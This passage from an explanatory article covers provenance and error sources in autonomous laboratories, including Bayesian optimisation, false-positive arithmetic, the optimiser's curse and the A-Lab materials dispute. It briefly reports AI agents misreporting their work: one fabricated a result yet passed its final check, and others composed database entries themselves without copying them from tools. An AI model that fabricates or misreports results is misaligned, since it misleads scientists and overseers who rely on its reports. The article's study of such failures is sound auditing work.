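# Provenance and error accountability in autonomous laboratories

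## What is an autonomous laboratory, and what does provenance mean there?

An autonomous laboratory, also called a self-driving laboratory, is one in which software selects the experiments, machines run them, and the results guide the next selection. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists build these laboratories because many of their problems involve searching through many candidates. The best catalyst, for example, may be one of thousands of possible mixtures, and a robot can test mixtures overnight. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) divides the typical system into automated instruments, an AI component that designs the experiments, and orchestration software that coordinates the two and manages the data.

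Provenance is the record of which samples, actions, instruments, data, code and decisions produced a result. Every laboratory needs some of this because people struggle to correct a result they cannot trace. An autonomous laboratory needs more because the people who must answer for a result may not have chosen the experiment, watched it run or looked at the data before the next experiment began.

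### The closed loop

In an invented example, a laboratory wants to make as much orange dye as possible by mixing a starting material with an oxidant, which removes electrons from it. The planning software has the results of ten earlier runs and proposes a recipe of two parts oxidant to one part starting material, left to react for an hour. Another program turns the recipe into commands. A robot dispenses 50 microlitres of starting material and 100 microlitres of oxidant, both at the same concentration, into a small well. It shakes the plate, waits, and passes a sample to an instrument that separates the mixture and draws a curve with a peak for each substance. Analysis software converts the area of the dye's peak into a yield of 40 per cent. The planning software adds that yield to its data, updates its model of how yield depends on the recipe, and proposes three parts oxidant for the next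 run.

This repeated cycle of proposing, running, measuring and interpreting is called the closed loop. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, warns that every step can fail separately. Software may translate a sound design into the wrong commands for a particular instrument. A robot may receive the right command but physically fail to carry it out, and a correct statistical analysis may answer the wrong question. In the dye experiment, any of these faults could still result in an ordinary-looking yield.

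The most common method for choosing the next recipe, according to Lee and colleagues, is Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the results so far. For any untried recipe *x*, the model gives a predicted yield μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*), and a rule called an acquisition function turns the two into a score. One common rule is the upper confidence bound:

score(*x*) = μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*)

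Here κ sets how much a recipe's uncertainty adds to its score. Suppose the model predicts 45 per cent, give or take 2, for recipe A, and 40 per cent, give or take 10, for recipe B. With κ = 1 the scores are 47 and 50, so the laboratory runs B, which has the lower predicted value but would give the model more information. With κ = 0.2 the scores are 45.4 and 42, so it runs A. Someone who later wants to know why the laboratory ran B needs more than a log entry naming the recipe. They also need the earlier data, the fitted model and the value of κ at that moment. Some newer systems leave the choice to an AI agent, a language model that plans, calls tools or instruments and acts over many steps. Any recorded reasons are then in text and tool calls, and there is no formula to recompute.

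### Automation and autonomy

Automation means that a machine carries out steps that a person fixed in advance, whereas an autonomous system chooses some of the steps itself, based on results. A robot working through 28 dye recipes written by a chemist is an example of automation, but the laboratory has some autonomy if the yield of the fifth recipe changes the sixth. *What is missing in autonomous discovery* (Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction between self-driving laboratories and high-throughput experimentation, where experts often design the experiments themselves or fix them at the start. Speed is a poor guide to autonomy. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, but that figure isn't evidence of who or what chooses them.

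Some laboratories use the opposite arrangement, in which an optimiser picks the recipes and a person does the pipetting. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assesses the whole connected system, including the people, so that a platform's label does not hide who is responsible for its objectives or for recovery from faults.

Several groups have published scales of autonomy. King's has six levels:

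| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Performs the calculations and searches that people request | Form the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: task | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result |
| 2: workflow | Joins several tasks and may propose experiments | Control the programme and intervene repeatedly |
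| 3: closed loop | Selects and runs experiments and updates a model within a fixed question | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4: research programme | Forms subsidiary questions and hypotheses within a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: open-ended | Identifies important problems and creates new concepts and methods | Do not intervene in the discovery process |

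The dye laboratory would be at level 3, but other scales would number it differently. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) describes five levels that parallel those for self-driving cars. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), a scale for large shared research facilities, treats "self-driving laboratory" as a synonym for its top level, 5. A level number therefore means little without the name of its scale. The term "closed loop" also needs some care. Canty, Bennett and colleagues point out in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that it implies no human intervention but often doesn't count restocking and maintenance.

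### What people still do

At the A-Lab, a materials science laboratory in Berkeley, robots mix, bake and X-ray powders overnight, and each result informs the next experiment. Scientific American reports that when a rack jams or an ingredient runs out, the work stops and a graduate student is alerted and logs in remotely to try to fix the problem. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* nevertheless cites the A-Lab as a loop that runs entirely without human supervision.

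In a real counterpart of the dye experiment, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, 2026) connected an AI agent to an instrument that separates mixtures and identifies molecules by mass. The agent proposed a screen of six oxidant systems at four strengths each, which chemists reviewed. Four controls brought the total to 28 wells. People prepared every reaction, approved limits on the campaign and switched on the agent's access to the instrument. The agent then chose the order of measurement, interpreted the data, flagged failed sample transfers and ranked the oxidants. During one stretch of 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. It had less freedom than the design allowed, because the researcher had asked it to measure every well.

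In biology, the Innovative Genomics Institute uses robotics and computer vision to isolate gut microbes from cattle and find those that feed methane producers. One automation engineer and one microbiologist run the $1 million set-up, and the institute's director, Brad Ringeisen, calls the robotics "an assist". In other biological work, the software does far more. An OpenAI agent connected to the robots of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran more than 36,000 reactions.

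### Provenance and its parts

*PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data or a thing, which others can use to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. W3C's *Prov primer* gives the size of an image as an example of metadata that is not provenance. For the dye, the pipette's last calibration is provenance, but the size of the data file is not.

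The execution record is the part of the provenance that covers what the machines physically did and measured, when, and with which device. For the dye run, it includes the dispensing at 02:14, the shaker's speed and the curve from the instrument. The decision record covers what a person or program proposed, the evidence they used, and who approved it. For the same run, it includes recipes A and B with their scores, the ten earlier results and the chemist who approved the limits.

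A command is a poor substitute for an execution record. King describes a robot instructed to dispense 100 microlitres that delivers a different volume because of calibration drift, a blockage or evaporation. King argues that a complete record needs both the command and the physical outcome, measured or inferred. Xu and colleagues also distinguish the conditions that the experiment realised from those that the instruments observed. If a blocked tip delivers 70 microlitres of oxidant to the dye well, the well holds 1.4 parts of oxidant instead of 2. If the record contains only the command, the model links the yield to the wrong recipe, and the next proposal builds on that mistake.

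A trace is the time-ordered sequence of recorded events from one experiment, instrument or agent. *Beyond FAIR Data* (Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate but synchronised traces for the sample, the instrument and the decisions, since a specimen may change slowly while instrument events follow one another rapidly. Each event should also carry the controller identity, which records whether a person, a script, an optimiser or an AI agent gave the command. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also links each event to the one that caused it. If the dye run yields nothing, these links let an investigator tell whether the proposal was bad, a safety check blocked an action, or a device failed. The framework also logs the differences between device clocks, because messages may not arrive in the order in which the devices acted. Much of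 the framework is still a design that has not been tested on hardware.

An audit is a check of a result against its provenance by someone or something other than its producer. An auditor of the dye result might measure the peak again from the raw curve and compare the volume the robot delivered with the volume it was commanded to deliver. Liu and colleagues arranged such checks. A separate measurement of the same curves in the instrument maker's software put the three runner-up oxidants at 7.4 to 8.2 per cent of the best one's response, compared with the agent's 6.8 to 8.2 per cent. Three organic chemists reviewed the identification of the dye, and a reference sample confirmed it. These are good checks on the interpretation, but they could not show whether a second reaction would give the same yield, because each recipe was run in only one well.

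### What a complete history contains

King wants every scientific claim to carry a machine-readable record of its evidence, with human and machine contributions marked apart. For a single result, the history needs eight parts:

| Part | In the dye experiment | What people cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | More oxidant raises the yield, up to a point | What the run was for |
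| Decision | B scored 50 and A scored 47, with κ = 1; the optimiser chose, within limits that a chemist approved | Why the laboratory ran this experiment and not another |
| Sample | Plate and well number, batch numbers of both solutions | Whether the instrument measured the right liquid |
| Action | Command for 100 microlitres; sensor reading that implies 70 | Whether the robot followed the recipe |
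| Instrument state | Last calibration, settings, room temperature | Whether drift could explain the yield |
| Raw data | The full curve before any processing | Whether another analysis would give another answer |
| Analysis | Code version, peak boundaries, runs left out | How the curve became "40 per cent" |
| Claim | "Three parts of oxidant work best", with the runs behind it | Which evidence supports the sentence |

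A claim-evidence link is a stored connection from a sentence or number in a report to the data and analysis that support it. It lets a reader trace the claim back to the experiment. The laboratory also needs to trace connections in the other direction, so that when somebody discovers a faulty pipette, it can find every claim that depends on that pipette.

### When nobody was there

Conventional laboratories have rarely kept a history this full and have relied on people to fill the gaps. King quotes a yeast protocol with the instruction to incubate a culture "with shaking overnight", which could mean 12 hours or 24, at 20 revolutions a minute or 400. The person who did the work usually knew the details, might have written them in a notebook, and could answer a colleague's question, but this was never very reliable. Maffettone and colleagues recommend recording data as close to the source as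 possible, since later entry by hand takes more effort and can lose information.

Kalinin and colleagues show how much of an experiment's history can be missing from ordinary files. They analysed 118,298 records from 2023 to 2026 from an atomic force microscope, which scans surfaces with a fine tip. Of the acquisition time, 50.8 per cent fell outside the hours of 8:00 to 18:00, but the files did not identify who or what was in control. About 80 per cent of the records did not identify the material under the tip. In the sessions that the team took to be manual, 31.8 per cent of acquisition time went on retries, where the operator took the same image again with different settings. Each retry implies that the operator judged something to be wrong with the previous attempt, but the files do not contain the reason. A colleague can still ask the operator after a manual session, but has no operator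 to ask if an optimiser ran the microscope overnight.

An AI agent cannot replace that witness. In Liu and colleagues' system, the agent starts each turn from the campaign's saved state rather than the earlier conversation. If someone later asks why it repeated a measurement, it generates a new explanation from whatever the system saved. Agents also now write notebook entries. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty called first seeing one a "really wild moment" (Riddle, 2026, *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*). A notebook entry written by an agent is its own account, so an auditor still needs the execution record to check it.

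Machines can in principle keep better records than people. King lists exact times, temperatures, liquid transfers and calibration records among the things a robotic system can save automatically. But it saves only what someone designed it to save. Liu and colleagues stored an ordered list of their agent's calls, 465 in the main campaign, with the arguments and result of each. Two gaps in their system involved human actions. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised the limit on measurements from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval step. A single log that also covers sample preparation and human interventions is still future work.

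## How do false findings arise in a closed loop?

A false finding is a reported result that reflects noise, a fault, selection or misinterpretation. The table goes through the dye experiment's loop step by step, with one example of each source of error.

| Source of error | How it could happen to the dye | Record that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or degraded material | The oxidant has partly decomposed in its bottle | Batch number, storage history, and a control well of known composition |
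| Robot fault | A blocked tip delivers 70 microlitres instead of 100 | Pressure, weight or camera reading for each transfer |
| Instrument drift | The detector reads 5 per cent higher by morning | Dated readings of a reference sample |
| Mistaken interpretation | The software measures the peak of a by-product | Raw curve, peak boundaries and code version |
| Selection of the best of many | The report gives the highest of 100 readings as the expected yield | A count of every run, including the poor ones |
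| False claim of novelty | The "new" dye is in an old patent | Databases and terms searched, with the date |
| Inaccurate report | The text describes three runs, but there was only one | Claim-evidence links from the text to the runs |

### Materials, robots and instruments

*Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these errors, which arose while a team at Argonne National Laboratory was building an autonomous laboratory for battery chemistry. The team wanted to know which solvents let a charged, strongly coloured molecule survive longest. The colour fades as the molecule breaks down, so a plate reader, which measures how much light each small well absorbs, can follow hundreds of samples at once. Air also bleaches the solution. In an early test, the team sealed a plate under film and read it outside the nitrogen-filled glovebox. Even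 the control wells lost colour, from the top layer down, because air was getting through the film. The absorbance readings alone could have been mistaken for the normal decay of an unstable molecule.

The plates also caused trouble, because manufacturers make most of them for watery biological samples, often from polystyrene, which many organic solvents dissolve. One solvent turned its well black almost immediately. Wells with ethyl methyl carbonate, one of the most common battery solvents, turned black within ten days. The slow failure is more dangerous in an unattended laboratory, because a run could begin with sound readings and end with readings of dissolved plastic. To catch the error later, someone would need to know what each plate was made of, which is easy to leave out of a record.

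The robot fault at Argonne was easier to see. The wells were narrow, and a misaligned robot once picked up the whole plate while trying to draw more liquid from another one. A person in the room would notice this at once, but an unattended robot needs a camera or sensor whose readings go into the execution record.

Instrument drift is a slow change in what an instrument reads for the same sample. It is especially harmful in a closed loop because the optimiser does not run experiments in random order. Suppose the dye detector reads steadily higher through the night while the optimiser gradually moves towards more oxidant. The drift then looks like a benefit of the oxidant, and analysing the yields cannot separate the two, though hourly readings of a reference sample can. Robertson and colleagues saw a similar effect even though their instrument was working properly. Within two hours, solvent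 condensed on the seal of a plate and shifted the measured spectra. The condensation was unpredictable, but shaking the plate between readings reduced it and using square wells made it substantially worse.

### Interpretation

Before settling on the plate readers, the Argonne team tried nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which identifies molecules by how their atoms respond to a magnetic field. The spectra contained overlapping groups of peaks, some of which moved and changed size as the sample's chemistry changed. Software had difficulty tracking them, and Robertson and colleagues judged the method too ambiguous to run without close human supervision.

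AI agents add errors of their own when they interpret data. In the analysis stage of *Crucible* (2026), a set of chemistry tasks that 14 models attempted, the most frequent error was to find the correct molecular formula but assign it to the wrong isomer, a molecule with the same atoms joined or arranged differently. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), some agents estimated nanoparticle sizes by looking at the image, although the task called for marking out each particle and measuring it against a calibrated scale. Mistakes like these come early, and every later average and conclusion depends on them.

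Choosing the wrong analysis is harder to spot than misreading a picture. *TxBench-PP* (2026), a test of agents on early drug research, includes a manual review of 1,834 failed runs. In most of them, the agent had looked at the data and done something plausible. Of the failures that reviewers could attribute to a scientific error, 71 per cent involved errors of method or calibration, such as a cutoff that was too strict or too loose. One task was to find the genes that cells need to survive using CRISPR, a gene-editing tool in which short "guide" sequences target chosen genes. The agent failed to remove guides that matched several places in the genome, so its list included many false hits from families of similar genes. A reader could not detect this error from the final list, but could find it in the analysis code, which lacks the filtering step.

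### Ten thousand hypotheses

Even with sound materials, machines and analysis, a laboratory that tests enough ideas will collect false findings. Suppose it tests 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1 per cent are true, using a test that detects 80 per cent of the true ones (its power) but also passes 5 per cent of the false ones (its false-positive rate). Then 80 of the 100 true hypotheses pass, along with 495 of the 9,900 false ones, so only 14 per cent of the laboratory's 575 hits are real.

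In general, if π is the share of hypotheses that are true, *P* the power and α the false-positive rate, then

share of hits that are real = π*P* / (π*P* + (1 − π)α)

The proportion of hits that are real depends heavily on the starting share π. If half of the 10,000 hypotheses were true, the same test would produce 4,000 true hits and 250 false ones, so 94 per cent of hits would be real. An autonomous laboratory that searches widely among unlikely candidates has a small π, so its hits deserve less trust than the same hits from a chemist who tests a few well-founded ideas.

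The cheapest remedy is to test every hit again:

| Stage | True hits | False hits | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| After one independent repeat | 64 | about 25 | 72% |
| After two independent repeats | 51 | about 1 | 98% |

Each repeat also rejects a fifth of the remaining true hits. After two repeats, barely half of the original 100 are left.

A reader who sees only the hits cannot do this arithmetic, because it also requires knowing about the 9,425 hypotheses that failed. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, propose that AI systems keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis that produced it. If that record included the failures, readers could use it to count the tests.

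### Why a repeat can fail

The figure of 72 per cent assumes that the repeat tests are independent, meaning that a false hit passed the first time by chance and has only a 5 per cent chance of passing again. If 100 of the 495 false hits came from one contaminated batch of reagent, and the laboratory repeats the tests with the same batch, all 100 pass again, as do about 20 of the other 395. The laboratory then has 64 true hits and about 120 false ones, so only 35 per cent are real. If the batch had caused all 495 false hits, only 11 per cent of the hits would be real after the repeat. This is worse than not repeating the tests, because the repeat would reject 16 true hits and no false ones.

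Repeats expose a fault that varies from run to run. The Argonne team once used a robotic syringe that pierced the cap of each vial to take a sample. Air leaked in through the punctures, and the results reproduced so poorly that the team looked for the cause. But a plate that dissolves in a particular solvent will dissolve in much the same way next time, so two runs that agree closely may have the same fault.

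A useful repeat therefore changes as much as the laboratory can, including the batch, plate, well position, instrument and analysis code. Robertson and colleagues ran parallel experiments on a high-resolution NMR machine and a small benchtop one. The two showed similar trends, which is good evidence that the benchtop instrument is reliable but would not reveal a fault in the solution if both samples came from the same stock. An auditor cannot tell from the results alone what two runs shared, but can compare their provenance records to list everything they had in common, and therefore everything their agreement does not test.

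### The best of a hundred identical formulations

A laboratory that looks for the best candidate also tends to overestimate how good it is, even if every measurement is unbiased. Suppose 100 formulations are identical and each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the average. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the "best" formulation will look about 12.5 per cent better than the average by luck alone. This expected error grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 7.7 per cent for 10 formulations to 16 per cent for 1,000.

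Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. A similar effect in auctions is the winner's curse, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01.

Real formulations usually differ, so part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) has a formula for the rest. It concerns language models that revise themselves, but the statistics are the same for recipes. With fresh measurements, the expected overstatement is

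(1 − *h*²) × σ × *m*

σ is the standard deviation of the measured results, *h*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and *m* is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates, about 2.5 for 100. For identical formulations, *h*² is 0, which gives the 12.5 per cent above. If the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, σ is 7.1 per cent and *h*² is one half, so the winner appears 17.7 per cent better than the average but is really about 8.9 per cent better.

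The curse can also lead a loop to adopt a worse recipe. Suppose a change to the recipe lowers the yield by 5 points, and the laboratory's comparisons have a noise of 5 points. The change will look like an improvement about 16 per cent of the time, and in those cases the apparent gain will average 2.6 points. A loop that adopts every apparent improvement would then build on the worse recipe. The danger is general because, as King points out, Bayesian optimisation mainly aims to locate an optimum, so the usual product of such a laboratory is the best of many noisy results.

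Measuring the winner again removes the overstatement, as long as the laboratory reports the new reading instead of the one that won. Bias is harder to remove. *Decision System Engineering* notes that if candidates have different biases, the winner is selected on bias as well as on merit. If a well at the edge of a plate always reads 10 per cent high, the recipe in it has a good chance of winning, and it will read 10 per cent high again if the robot repeats it in the same place.

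### Novelty and the written report

Measurements of a sample cannot by themselves show that a material is new, because novelty also depends on what other people have made before. A literature search may miss an old paper that used another name for the compound. An agent could also report a known compound as a discovery if it identifies the right formula but the wrong isomer. Misread X-ray diffraction patterns were part of the dispute over the A-Lab's new materials.

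A correct result can become a false one at the last step, when the system records what happened. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025) compares systems that extract molecular structures from 424 graphics. Its analysis replays the tool calls of two general-purpose agents, Claude Code and Codex, to check whether each structure in the output matched one that a tool had returned. Claude Code had written or edited 71 per cent of its incorrect reaction products itself, and Codex 73 per cent. Copied and composed structures look alike in the finished database, but the record of tool calls shows which are which.

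Agents also sometimes report work they did not do. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent fabricated a result instead of computing it and still passed the check on its final answer.

### How one error steers the next experiment

A closed loop immediately uses a wrong result to choose the next experiments, whereas in a conventional study the result may sit in a table until somebody questions it. A false failure can outlast a false success because the loop stops collecting the data that would contradict it. Suppose the dye recipe with three parts oxidant really gives a yield of 55 per cent, but a fault makes it read 80. The optimiser will choose similar recipes for the next few runs, and their yields will come back near 55. The error wastes those runs, but their results correct the model. Now suppose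 that a blocked tip makes the same recipe read 20. The model may predict 22 per cent, give or take 3, for that region. With κ = 1 its score is 25, against 47 for recipe A, so the optimiser is unlikely to return there and the best recipe stays undiscovered.

A case from drug research shows how a very small slip can lead an AI agent to a wrong answer. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026), published in September, describes a chemistry agent that was asked whether a molecule had a known hepatobiliary side effect, one that affects the liver, gallbladder or bile ducts. The question matches an example in *ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024), and the two are very probably the same case. The agent in *ChemToolAgent* ran on the language model GPT-4o and had 29 tools.

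The question gave the molecule in SMILES, a notation that writes a chemical structure as a line of text. The agent correctly chose a tool that predicts side effects, but it put the label "SMILES:" in front of the structure, and the tool rejected the input as invalid. The agent passed the same labelled text to a second tool, which converts SMILES strings to a standard form, and got the same error. It concluded that the structure was invalid. It then asked a general-purpose language model about compounds with "isothiazolone and sulfonamide-like structures". This description was also wrong, since the molecule's ring has two nitrogen atoms and an isothiazolone ring has one. The general model returned cautions about possible toxicity, and the agent answered "Yes", although the correct answer was "No".

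Yu and colleagues found the mistake because the question came from a test set with an answer key. A chemistry expert and two doctoral students reviewed the questions that the agent had failed and classified the errors. The log of tool calls contained the stray label and both error messages. This kind of mistake was rare, since inaccurate or inconsistent tools caused more than 99 per cent of the 102 errors on that test set. Nothing outside the test depended on the answer. But a working laboratory would have no answer key, and a "Yes" might be enough for it to drop the compound. Nobody would then make the compound, so no later experiment would show that the agent had been wrong.

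Agents still mishandle molecular strings two years after *ChemToolAgent*. In *DrugCoding* (2026), a comparison of programming agents on drug-discovery tasks, three general-purpose systems each passed a wrong string or pair of molecules to a tool between 398 and 494 times. The specialised agent did so 111 times.

The stray label produced error messages, but some failures produce none. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a large collection of scientific tools, examines cases where the agent gets an incomplete or unsuitable result and writes a fluent answer from it. The fault may lie in the agent, the tool or the software between them, so an investigator needs records from all three. Errors that stay dormant are even harder to trace. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that introduced disturbances into scientific agents' work and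 compared each run with an undisturbed one. Some effects appeared only when the agent reused the affected information, several turns after the step that caused them.

Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs. After that mistake, the agent went on to solve the task in only 30.5 per cent of runs, and in 38.5 per cent it never detected the error. A step that followed a wrong step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong than one that followed a correct step. That ratio comes from software and computer-use tasks, and only 102 of the runs were scientific, all of them data analysis, so the numbers for a laboratory could be quite different. They may be worse, because Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often recovered thanks to rich feedback from their environment. Laboratory errors can be harder to notice, since a well with the wrong liquid in it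 still gives a yield measurement instead of the error message that a broken program usually prints.

An agent may also adjust its own aims in response to bad data. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) gives the example of a drug-design agent that increases the weight on solubility in the next round after its candidates repeatedly fail a solubility limit. This is sensible if the solubility predictions are right, but wrong predictions skew the whole next round. An auditor who looks only at the new candidates will find their design reasonable for the stated weights, and will have reason to suspect the change only if the record links the new weight to the failures that prompted it.

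If an agent picks a form of a protein that has nothing to do with the disease, every later search for a drug against that form is worthless, however well the agent carries it out. *Mozi* (2026) therefore proposes that the output of each stage pass a quality check before the next stage can use it. The argument is persuasive for errors that a check can recognise, but a wrong yield that looks plausible would pass.

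### What automation improves

Robots don't get tired, skip a row of wells or forget to record a volume. Automation can also make repeats much faster. With the Argonne team's original method, in which a person filled and sealed each tube and one instrument measured them in turn, 15 combinations of molecule and electrolyte took four months of instrument time. The final system, with a pipetting robot and two plate readers, could handle 768 samples a week. At that rate, the 10,000 tests above would take 13 weeks, and repeating all 575 hits would take less than one more week, compared with almost 13 years at the original method's pace.

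Most of that gain came from measuring many wells in parallel, and the figures describe capacity, not accuracy. The robotic methods compare less favorably on accuracy. The hand-filled tubes had a piston seal that kept air out for one to four weeks, which gave the team high confidence in the measured lifetimes. The robotic methods needed another way to keep air out, and the plate readers had one only once they were inside a glovebox.

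The evidence is clearer that good design removes transcription errors. ChemEAGLE, the specialised system in *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature*, took 97 to 98 per cent of its products and reactants directly from a tool's output, while the two general-purpose agents did so for fewer than 60 per cent. A structure that software copies between steps can still be wrong, but the error then lies in the tool that produced it, where an auditor can find it and correct every entry from the same source.

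## What did the dispute over the A-Lab's new materials show?

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab in Berkeley had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. A few months later, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that none of them was new. In January 2026 the A-Lab team corrected its paper in *Nature*, reduced the count to 36, and explained that "new" had meant new to the laboratory's own software. The dispute was about what the powders were and whether other people had already made them; nobody doubted that the robots had made powders and measured them with X-rays.

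### How the A-Lab chose what to make

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of crystal structures and their calculated energies. Szymanski and colleagues started with the entries marked "theoretical", which have no counterpart in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a catalogue of about 200,000 entries for known crystals. They kept the entries calculated to be stable or very nearly stable. To exclude known materials, they removed every composition that appeared in a handbook of inorganic substances or in a dataset extracted by software from more than 24,000 papers. That left 432 candidates. Calculations suggested that 146 of these would be stable in air, and the team chose 58 whose ingredients were easy to get.

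The team acknowledged that this screen was not exhaustive and later found earlier reports of a few targets. It still said that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody had previously reported making 52 of the 58 targets.

For each target, software trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients and a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and ground the product, and an X-ray instrument scanned it for eight minutes. If less than half of the product was the target, another algorithm used the result to propose a different recipe. The laboratory tried 355 recipes, and 37 per cent produced their target.

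### How X-rays identify a powder

A crystal repeats a small block of atoms, the unit cell, in every direction. The length of the cell's edge is its lattice parameter. X-rays reflect from the parallel layers of atoms in the crystal, and the reflections reinforce one another only at angles that satisfy Bragg's law:

λ = 2*d* sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, *d* is the spacing between layers, and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. The instrument plots the detected intensity against 2θ, which gives a series of peaks called a diffraction pattern. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the layers. Their heights depend on which atoms are in the layers, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly. A powder that contains several compounds gives several overlapping patterns.

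To work out what a powder contains, a chemist proposes one or more structures, calculates the pattern they would give, and adjusts details such as the cell size and the amount of each compound until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. This is Rietveld refinement. A common measure of the remaining mismatch is

*R* = √[Σ*w*(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ*wy*²]

where *y* is the measured intensity at each angle, *ŷ* is the calculated intensity, and *w* gives more weight to the more precise readings. A low *R* means that the proposed structures can explain the pattern. Other structures may explain it just as well.

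At the A-Lab, a neural network first identified the compounds in each sample by comparing the sample's pattern with simulated patterns of known compounds and of the target. The team simulated the target patterns from calculated structures because it had no measured ones. A second program then did the refinement. Szymanski and colleagues had trained it on only eight patterns, all from samples of one lithium manganese oxide, and rewarded it for reducing *R* in few steps. They tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds, where it recovered roughly the right proportions. The A-Lab's targets were much more complicated, with up to six elements each. If the automatic refinement fitted poorly, a person analysed the pattern.

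### Atoms that share places

In many inorganic solids, two elements can occupy the same set of positions in the crystal. The crystal is ordered if each element occupies its own positions within that set, and disordered if the two elements are distributed among the positions at random. The proportions of the elements in a disordered crystal can often vary continuously, as they do when sodium chloride and potassium chloride crystallise together. Chemists call such a series a solid solution.

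Standard quantum-mechanical calculations have difficulty with disorder because they require a whole atom at each position, not three-quarters of a magnesium atom and a quarter of a nickel atom. The Materials Project therefore contains only ordered structures. Some of its entries are ordered versions of materials that chemists have known for decades in disordered form. Such an entry is labeled "theoretical" because no measured crystal matches it exactly. A laboratory trying to make it may produce the known disordered material and mistake it for the predicted one.

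Leeman and colleagues point out that a crystal's degree of order affects its magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties, so a prediction about the ordered crystal may be wrong for the disordered one.

### The four errors

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised concerns about the paper on X soon after publication. According to Chemistry World (2024), Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then contacted him to propose a fuller analysis. Their group examined the 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes and found at least one of four types of error in 35 of them.

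| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the pattern very badly | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆: several measured peaks have no explanation |
| The structure used in the refinement differs from the predicted one | 8 | KMn₃O₆: the prediction has potassium in fixed places, the file has it disordered |
| A disordered version is known, and nothing shows that the product is ordered | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆: the known disordered mineral structure fits adequately |
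| The compound was already in the crystal catalogue | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆: chemists reported it in 1993 |

The numbers add up to 53 because many compounds had more than one error; Ba₂ZrSnO₆ had three. When Leeman and colleagues refined its pattern themselves, they could account for all the obvious peaks with two of the starting materials and two known compounds. Only 21 per cent of the powder by weight had the target's composition, and that portion was a disordered form already in the catalogue.

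The exception was CaFe₂P₂O₉, which Leeman and colleagues agreed the A-Lab had convincingly made. It wasn't new either, because mineralogists had described it in 2023 as the mineral crocobelonite. The description came out after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper, so the claim of novelty may have been correct at submission but wrong by publication. A record of a novelty search therefore needs to include the date of the search.

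### Working through Mg₃NiO₄

The simplest case to check is an oxide with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. The A-Lab failed to make it, but the team then reground the product by hand, reheated it and counted it as a success.

In the predicted structure, nickel sits at the corners of each cubic cell and magnesium at the centres of its faces. Along an edge of the cube, layers with equal numbers of nickel and magnesium atoms alternate with layers whose only metal is magnesium. In the disordered structure, nickel and magnesium occupy these positions at random, so every layer has the same average composition.

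The structure file that the team supplied gives a lattice parameter of 4.2031 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). For layers with that spacing and X-rays of 1.5406 ångströms, a common laboratory wavelength, Bragg's law gives

sin θ = 1.5406 / (2 × 4.2031) = 0.183, so 2θ = 21.1°

At 21.1°, reflections from neighbouring layers are exactly out of step, so they cancel if the layers are all alike but leave a peak if the layers alternate. The peak should be easy to see, because nickel has more than twice as many electrons as magnesium, but the A-Lab's pattern has no peak at that angle.

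The cell size is a second check. In a solid solution, the lattice parameter usually changes in proportion to the composition, a rule known as Vegard's law. Pure magnesium oxide has a lattice parameter of 4.2140 ångströms and pure nickel oxide one of 4.1718. If a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel, the rule gives

0.75 × 4.2140 + 0.25 × 4.1718 = 4.2035

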